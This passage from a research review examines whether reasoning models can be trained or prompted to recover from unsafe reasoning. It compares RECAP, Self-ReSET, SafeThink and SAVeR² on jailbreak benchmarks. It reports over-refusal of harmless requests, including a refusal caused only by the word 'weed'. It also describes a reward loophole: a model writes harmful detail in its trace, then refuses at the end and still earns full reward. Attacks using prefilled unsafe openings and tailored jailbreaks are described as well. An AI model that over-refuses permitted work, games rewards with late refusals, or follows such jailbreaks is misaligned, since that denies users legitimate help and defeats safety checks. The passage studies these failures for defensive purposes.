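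Training against self-jailbreaking could therefore remove good revisions along with bad ones. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained on STAR-1 that refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed". Yong and Bach's repair also used examples from STAR-1. They and Mao and colleagues tested their repaired models on harmful requests and reasoning problems, which can't reveal a rise in over-refusal.

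A good revision usually relies on something in the request itself, such as the fact that a Python process is software, whereas the excuses in Yong and Bach's study rely on a purpose that the user never mentioned. This distinction is useful for direct requests but fails under a jailbreak, where the user may supply a false purpose.

### Counting changes in both directions

Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 harmful requests and records whether it is heading for a safe or an unsafe answer at some point in its trace, then checks the final answer. There are four possible outcomes, shown here with invented numbers:

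| | Safe after | Unsafe after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe before | 810 (stays safe) | 90 (harmful revision) |
| Unsafe before | 40 (recovery) | 60 (stays unsafe) |

The model recovers in 40 of the 100 cases that were heading for an unsafe answer, a recovery rate of 40%. It makes a harmful revision in only 10% of the cases that were heading for a safe answer, but there are 900 of those, so 90 become unsafe. Further reasoning therefore raises the number of unsafe outcomes from 100 to 150. With this starting point, a harmful revision rate of just 4.4% (40 out of 900) would cancel out the recoveries.

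Mao and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B's answers with thinking on and off, and found that harmful answers were 10.6 percentage points more common with thinking on. If the answers with thinking off stand in for the model's answers before reasoning, harmful revisions outnumbered recoveries by roughly 106 per 1,000 requests. There could have been 110 harmful revisions and 4 recoveries, or 250 and 144. To estimate the actual numbers, researchers would have to compare the answers request by request, with several samples of each because a model's answers vary between runs.

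Harmless requests need a separate table, with "refuses" and "answers" in place of "unsafe" and "safe". In that table, changing from a refusal to an answer is an improvement. A model that never revised a refusal would have no harmful revisions in the first table, but it would keep every mistaken refusal in the second.

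## Can safety recovery be trained or prompted directly?

Some teams have trained models to recover from unsafe reasoning, and others have prompted them to do so while they reason. If either approach works easily, the models must already have much of the ability. The additions researchers needed to bring it out also suggest what training on mathematics alone would not provide.

### Starting from someone else's bad reasoning

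*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* first tests how easily a bad opening affects the rest of a model's reasoning. The researchers took the first 200 words of the reasoning traces that the smallest distilled DeepSeek model (1.5 billion parameters) wrote for harmful requests, and had larger models continue from them. The 32-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers fell from 72.2% to 35.1%. When the smallest model instead continued from the 32B model's openings, its share of safe answers rose from 14.0% to 51.1%. The models mostly followed the opening they were given, whether it was safe or unsafe. Bad openings had a smaller effect in mathematics, where the 32B model's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 82.8%.

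The paper's training method, RECAP, has the model continue from such openings. A harmful request comes with the start of a plan to comply, or a harmless request with the start of a refusal. The unsafe openings came from a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and the overcautious ones from a copy of that model that the researchers had made too quick to refuse. The reward depends only on the final answer, which should be safe if the request was harmful and helpful if it wasn't.

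RECAP uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and trains only on the tokens after the prefilled opening, so unlike ordinary GRPO, it doesn't reinforce the initial mistake when an attempt succeeds. RECAP also prevents the shortcut that Kumar and colleagues found in mathematics, where a model could earn the full reward without correcting anything. All attempts at a prefilled request start from the same bad opening, so the model has to depart from it to earn a high reward.

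The researchers trained two distilled DeepSeek models on 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones and 3,000 mathematics problems. They added flawed openings to half of the safety prompts and none of the mathematics. For comparison, they also trained models on the same data by SFT and by ordinary reinforcement learning without flawed openings. These are the results for the Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters, in percent:

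| Test | Before | SFT | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, safe answers | 57.8 | 73.5 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| The same requests with an unsafe opening | 45.1 | 57.5 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| WildJailbreak, safe answers | 24.4 | 71.6 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Fortress (expert-written jailbreaks), safe answers | 60.8 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 86.8 |
| XSTest (harmless requests), helpful answers | 90.4 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
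| MATH500, correct answers | 81.0 | 81.9 | 82.2 | 83.6 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning was enough to make nearly every answer to direct requests safe. RECAP made the most difference on jailbreaks and when the reasoning started from a planted bad opening. The jailbreak result is more encouraging because those tests had no planted opening, so RECAP's training seems to help in more ordinary use. RECAP also avoided the over-refusal that ordinary reinforcement learning caused in this model. That benefit may depend on the model, since the 14-billion-parameter model had no such problem on XSTest after ordinary reinforcement learning.

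The unsafe openings used in training and testing came from different models, but both models were distilled DeepSeek models built on Qwen, so their traces are probably similar. The 98.7% may therefore overstate how well RECAP would handle unfamiliar kinds of bad reasoning.

### Pushing the model back again

The researchers also tried to undo the recovery, in one test by supplying the entire unsafe trace and making the model answer immediately. The RECAP models answered safely 98.1% and 96.5% of the time, compared with 70.3% and 73.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The models could not correct the trace, so their refusals must have come from the answer stage. RECAP evidently trained them to abandon bad reasoning even without writing out what was wrong with it.

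In the other test, the researchers let the model recover, told it to set aside its reasoning and start again, and then inserted the unsafe opening a second time, and later a third. Out of 313 requests, unsafe answers rose from 4 to 6 to 8 for the RECAP model, and from 65 to 93 to 95 for the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The instruction to start again is a prompt to reconsider, much like those that help models correct their algebra, but here it made the RECAP model slightly less safe and the other model considerably less safe.

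These attacks repeat a fixed opening rather than tailoring it to the model. In Struppek and colleagues' tests, a tailored opening usually got past GPT-OSS 120B. A RECAP model might have a similar weakness.

The results depended heavily on how the openings were used. The model did worse when every harmful request came with an unsafe opening than when only half did, apparently because it no longer practised starting safely by itself. Longer openings helped up to about 500 words, but at 700 both safety and helpfulness declined. Training with safe openings worked less well than training with no openings at all. A model that starts from safe reasoning can earn its reward by continuing, so it never has to practise recovering from unsafe reasoning.

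When started from an unsafe opening, the 14B RECAP model revised an earlier claim or recognised an unsafe statement in 83.4% of its traces, as judged by GPT-4o, compared with 59.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. On jailbreaks without an opening, the figures were 74.2% and 43.9%. The increase in reflection came with safer answers, although the mathematics results showed that more reflection doesn't always mean more correction.

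### Starting from the model's own bad reasoning

Zhang and colleagues designed Self-ReSET around their objection that fixed openings differ from a model's own mistakes, which also change as it learns. The method collects new mistakes throughout training:

1. The model reasons about a request and answers it. A guard model then labels every token of the trace according to whether the reasoning has become unsafe by that point.
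2. If the guard flags two tokens in a row, the method cuts the trace at the first flagged token and stores the request together with the trace up to there.
3. The model later restarts from that stored trace and makes 16 attempts at finishing it.
4. Each attempt earns 1 or 0. For a harmful request, it earns 1 if the final answer is safe. For a harmless one, the answer must be safe and must not be a refusal.
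5. DAPO makes the successful continuations more likely and the failed ones less likely.

The store holds 256 traces, and new ones replace the oldest, so the model trains mostly on recent mistakes. If a restarted attempt fails, the method doesn't store it, which prevents errors from compounding.

This works only if the model sometimes recovers already, since it learns nothing from a trace when all 16 attempts fail. But the starting rate can be low. If a model recovers from a particular trace 8% of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.92¹⁶, or about 74%. The distilled 7B DeepSeek model recovered from 8% to 17% of its own unsafe traces before training, so reinforcement learning had some successful recoveries to reinforce.

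Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 250 WildJailbreak requests, using a different guard model as the judge. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

| Starting model | Before | Ordinary safety reinforcement learning | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1 | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.8 | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |

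Self-ReSET did best on all three models, by a wide margin on the two Qwen models and a narrow one on the Llama model. The trained Qwen3-8B still answered 96.4% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 98.8% before training, so the gains didn't come from refusing everything.

The RECAP figures come from a reproduction by Zhang and colleagues, because the original code wasn't public yet. They also used a simpler, all-or-nothing reward, a type that the original RECAP paper found worked less well on jailbreaks. RECAP's poor result on Qwen3-8B is therefore only weak evidence against the method.

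It's also unclear whether Self-ReSET does better because it uses the model's own mistakes. RECAP's unsafe openings came from the distilled 7B DeepSeek model, which is also in the table. Those openings were in that model's own style, at least at the beginning of training, yet on that model RECAP beat ordinary reinforcement learning by only 4.4 points, while Self-ReSET beat it by 20.8. Perhaps the mistakes have to stay up to date as the model changes. But Self-ReSET also cuts each trace where it starts to go wrong instead of at a fixed length, and it uses stored traces whenever it has any. These differences could explain some of the gap.

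In a harder test, the models had to continue from complete unsafe traces that they had produced before training. Qwen3-8B gave a safe final answer 2.8% of the time before training, 40.6% after either ordinary reinforcement learning or RECAP, and 81.1% after Self-ReSET. The distilled 7B model improved less, from 8.4% to 39.7%. So training can greatly improve recovery, but the gain varies between models.

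The methods did much worse on the test of small, innocent-looking steps towards compliance, where the harm in the traces was hard to detect. Both distilled models scored 0 before training. RECAP raised the Qwen-based one to 2.0% and the Llama-based one to 10.5%. Self-ReSET raised them to 23.5% and 37.0%, so they still failed on most requests. The guard model may be partly responsible, because it probably missed many of the subtler unsafe traces during training, and the models being trained would then have had little chance to practise on them.

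Self-ReSET also rewards safe final answers without checking the text before them. A model could write harmful detail in its continued trace, refuse at the end and earn the full reward. Struppek and colleagues counted similar late refusals as successful attacks. Cutting the trace early means each attempt starts with less harmful text, but it doesn't remove this incentive.

### A reminder at the right moment

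SafeThink, the method in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, leaves the reasoning model unchanged. As the reasoning model proposes each step, a separate safety model scores it from −1 to 1. If the score is below 0, SafeThink rejects the step and adds the phrase "Wait, think safely", and the reasoning model writes a new step.

The method's reported 30 to 60% reductions in jailbreak success are mostly in percentage points. For R1-Onevision, a model that handles text and images, success on one set of attacks fell from 69.1% to 5.7%. An attack counts as successful if the trace or the answer is harmful in any of three attempts, so refusing after a harmful trace doesn't lower the success rate. Accuracy on a visual mathematics test hardly changed, going from 65.2% to 65.0% in one of the paper's examples.

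Reminders in the first one to three steps gave most of the benefit, and the reasoning then tended to stay safe without further reminders. The researchers suggest that the model forms its overall plan early and fills it in over the rest of the trace.

The choice of words is even more relevant here. The researchers had GPT-4 suggest short phrases, then measured how safe the next steps were after each one and how much the phrase changed the model's behaviour. Phrases that mentioned safety brought the reasoning above the safety threshold, while "Wait, think again" left it below. In Tsui's experiments, a plain "Wait" was enough to get models to fix most planted errors in mathematics. This suggests that a model checking its work looks for ordinary errors unless it is prompted to consider safety. If RLVR on mathematics makes a model write "wait" more often, that may do little to make its responses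 to harmful requests safer.

The models could produce safe continuations but rarely did so without help. Without the reminder, even the safest of up to 20 sampled next steps fell short of the threshold. With the reminder, 2 samples were enough. This supports the idea that reasoning training leaves some of a model's safety intact but hard to elicit.

SafeThink isn't quite a test of recovery, though. It discards the step that failed the check, whereas a model on its own would have to continue from that step. An outside safety model also triggers the intervention, and recognizing when to intervene may be the hardest part of recovery.

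The paper attributes the loss of safety in these models mainly to reinforcement learning, but its six models were trained in different ways. It classes R1-Onevision and OpenVLThinker as trained by reinforcement learning, and LLaVA-CoT as trained to imitate worked reasoning. It is inconsistent about which group LlamaV-o1 belongs to, and it doesn't clearly assign VLAA-Thinker or Vision-R1 to either. SafeThink worked on all six, so reinforcement learning isn't the only kind of training that produces the ability the reminder brings out.

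R1-Onevision is still hard to reconcile with the hopeful claim. Attacks succeeded against it 69.1% of the time, compared with 19.1% for Qwen2.5-VL, the model it was built from. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of any other training, but any self-correction R1-Onevision learned didn't protect it from these attacks.

### Imitation or reward?

Developers can also try to teach safe reasoning through SFT, which is cheaper than reinforcement learning and needs no reward model. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared the two methods using the same harmful requests from STAR-1. The SFT models imitated STAR-1's written examples of safe reasoning. The reinforcement learning models wrote their own responses, and a reward model scored each response, including its reasoning trace.

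| Model and training | AttaQ (safety, 0 to 1) | AIR-Bench (safety, 0 to 1) | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| + SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% | 47.5% |
| + reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2% | 59.5% |
| + SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7% | 59.8% |
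| + reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2% | 58.3% |

Reinforcement learning produced slightly better safety scores than SFT each time. On AttaQ, the distilled model gained 0.41 points from reinforcement learning and 0.39 from SFT. The choice of examples made a larger difference. SFT on SafeChain, another collection of safe reasoning, left the distilled model's AttaQ score at 0.37 and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 0.73 to 0.49. A third model, IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny Preview, gained only 0.02 from SFT on STAR-1. Jia and colleagues suggest that the examples, which came from DeepSeek-R1, suited the distilled DeepSeek model better. So the main weakness of imitation may be that it needs examples that fit the model.

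None of these tests used targeted jailbreaks or unsafe openings, so they can't show which method teaches recovery better. The RECAP experiments can, because their SFT and ordinary reinforcement learning models learned from the same data. The SFT models did slightly better on Fortress at both sizes. But when started from unsafe openings, the smaller reinforcement learning model gave safe answers 79.2% of the time, against 57.5% for the smaller SFT model. For the larger models, the figures were 80.5% and 59.1%. This agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found in long multiplication, where reinforcement learning taught models to reject wrong answers on unfamiliar problems better than imitation did.

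Jia and colleagues also examined what happens after words such as "wait", "hmm" and "but". They collected passages of reflection from the distilled model before its safety training, and had each version of the model read the same passages. At each reflective word, they measured the entropy of the model's predictions for the next token:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over every possible next token, each with probability p. The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. On harmful requests, the entropy averaged 0.24 bits before safety training, 0.12 after SFT and 0.09 after reinforcement learning. For a choice between two tokens, 0.24 bits corresponds to probabilities of about 96% and 4%, and 0.09 bits to about 99% and 1%. On AIME problems, the entropy was much higher and fell by a smaller proportion, from 3.12 bits to 2.73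 after SFT and 3.00 after reinforcement learning.

They conclude that reinforcement learning suppresses unsafe exploration while leaving the model free to explore in mathematics. The claim about mathematics is reasonable, but low entropy on harmful requests shows only that the model's next word is predictable, not that its response will be safe. The original model already had fairly low entropy on harmful requests, and it was the least safe of the three.

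Still, the result raises the possibility, which the hopeful claim leaves out, that a model might become safer by wavering less on harmful requests while still exploring alternatives on problems that need it. This result is compatible with RECAP's finding that safer models reflected more, since a model can revise its reasoning often and be quite certain each time about where to go next.

Another approach, corrective intervention, falls between copying examples and exploring freely. Zhang and colleagues describe it as inserting a cue to turn back into prepared traces that have gone wrong, then training the model with DPO. In the 2024 backtracking experiments, models trained with DPO reset far more often than those trained with SFT. Zhang and colleagues object that prepared traces teach a fixed pattern of recovery, which may not fit the mistakes a model makes under an unfamiliar attack. Their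 comparison doesn't include corrective intervention, so it doesn't test this objection directly.

### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

RECAP and Self-ReSET reward a safe ending, however the model gets there. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, also reward the reasoning. They first fine-tune a model on responses to 100 harmful requests, to give it a basic pattern of assessing the request, explaining the danger, refusing and offering something safer. Then they use GRPO with a reward made of four parts:

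R = safety reasoning + harmlessness + consistency + usefulness

The first part requires the trace to include an assessment of whether the request is dangerous. The second checks both the trace and the answer for harmful content, so a late refusal no longer gets full marks. The third checks that the trace and answer agree, and the fourth rewards a refusal that also offers constructive advice. GPT-4o grades the responses using written guidance for each request.

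Results on BSA, a benchmark that scores the reasoning trace and the answer separately, suggest that rewarding safe answers alone can leave the reasoning largely unchanged. Before training, the distilled 7B DeepSeek model gave safe answers 71.8% of the time, but only 24.6% of its traces passed. GRPO with a single safety reward raised safe answers to 98.8%, but passing traces only to 27.3%. With all four rewards, safe answers reached 98.9% and passing traces 77.9%. A trace might fail because it never identified the danger, not because it contained harmful detail, so the pass rate doesn't measure how often models recovered. With the single reward, the smallest model's passing traces rose from 11.0% to 26.6%, which was still low.

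Both rewards seem to contribute. Without the reward for harmless content, the 7B model's share of safe answers on WildJailbreak fell from 98.4% to 66.4%. Without the reward for consistency, that share fell only to 93.2%, but a combined score for safe reasoning and answers on BSA fell from 78.0 to 47.9.

Sun and colleagues also try to prevent safety training from damaging a model's other abilities. At each training step, they calculate the direction in which safety training would move the model's parameters, g_s, and the direction that reasoning training would choose, g_r. If the two conflict, they remove the conflicting part of the safety update:

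g̃_s = g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] × g_r

Here g_s · g_r is negative when the two directions conflict. For example, if g_s is (1, −1) and g_r is (0, 1), the safety update would undo some of the effect of reasoning training. The formula changes the safety update to (1, 0), which removes the conflict. If the directions don't conflict, the safety update stays the same.

The guarantee is exact only for very small steps. In practice, the 7B model's average on five tests of general ability fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, and its score on one coding benchmark fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. Removing the projection lowered scores by another 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. The method therefore reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it, as the paper claims.

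Over-refusal was a larger problem. Before safety training, the 7B model refused 4.7% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. It refused 47.7% after safety training without harmless examples and 22.3% after training that included them. Self-ReSET led to much less over-refusal on XSTest, though the two studies used different training data and tests.

The same method worked on the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which had already been through RLVR and some reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Before the new training, the model gave safe answers to 94.6% of the BSA requests, but only 38.0% of its traces passed. The new training raised the share of passing traces to 73.0%. Extensive reasoning training hadn't made even this very capable model reason well about harm consistently, but rewarding it for doing so helped.

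### What mathematics would have to supply

Safety recovery can be learned. Training greatly improved it in every model that Zhang and colleagues tried, and a model can get some of the benefit without explicit practice at recovering. In the RECAP study, ordinary reinforcement learning never showed the Llama-based model a flawed opening, yet its share of safe answers after such an opening rose from 45.1% to 79.2%. Recovery can therefore be a side effect of training on another reward, which must be possible if reinforcement learning for reasoning is to improve it.

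But the other reward in this case was also about safety. It signaled which answers were harmful, which a reward for mathematics never does. The reminder in SafeThink supplies the same information in a single word and does not work without that word. These are good reasons to doubt that rewards for mathematics and code alone would dependably produce recovery, even if they make a model better at stopping to check its work.

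Most of the models in these experiments learned to reason by distillation, so their poor recovery before safety training is weak evidence about the effect of RLVR. The ordinary reinforcement learning in the RECAP study included 3,000 mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. Those problems might have helped the model recover, but the study did not include a model trained on them alone.

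The experiments also offer a clue about whether the skill transfers in the other direction. If recovery is a general ability, practising it on harmful requests should also help a model correct a failing solution in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it did, because their models scored 1.0 to 2.7 points higher on the 2024 AIME after Self-ReSET training, even though that training included no mathematics problems. But on the 2025 AIME, the changes ranged from −0.8 to +0.4 points. Each competition has only 30 problems, so mathematics accuracy probably barely changed.

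That's evidence against a single skill that works in every domain, but only mild evidence, because overall accuracy is a poor measure of self-correction. Models often can't recognise their own errors in hard mathematics, even when they're willing to look for them. Tsui's planted errors would be a fairer test, since models can usually recognise those. If Self-ReSET also made a model correct more of them, the case for a shared habit would be much stronger.
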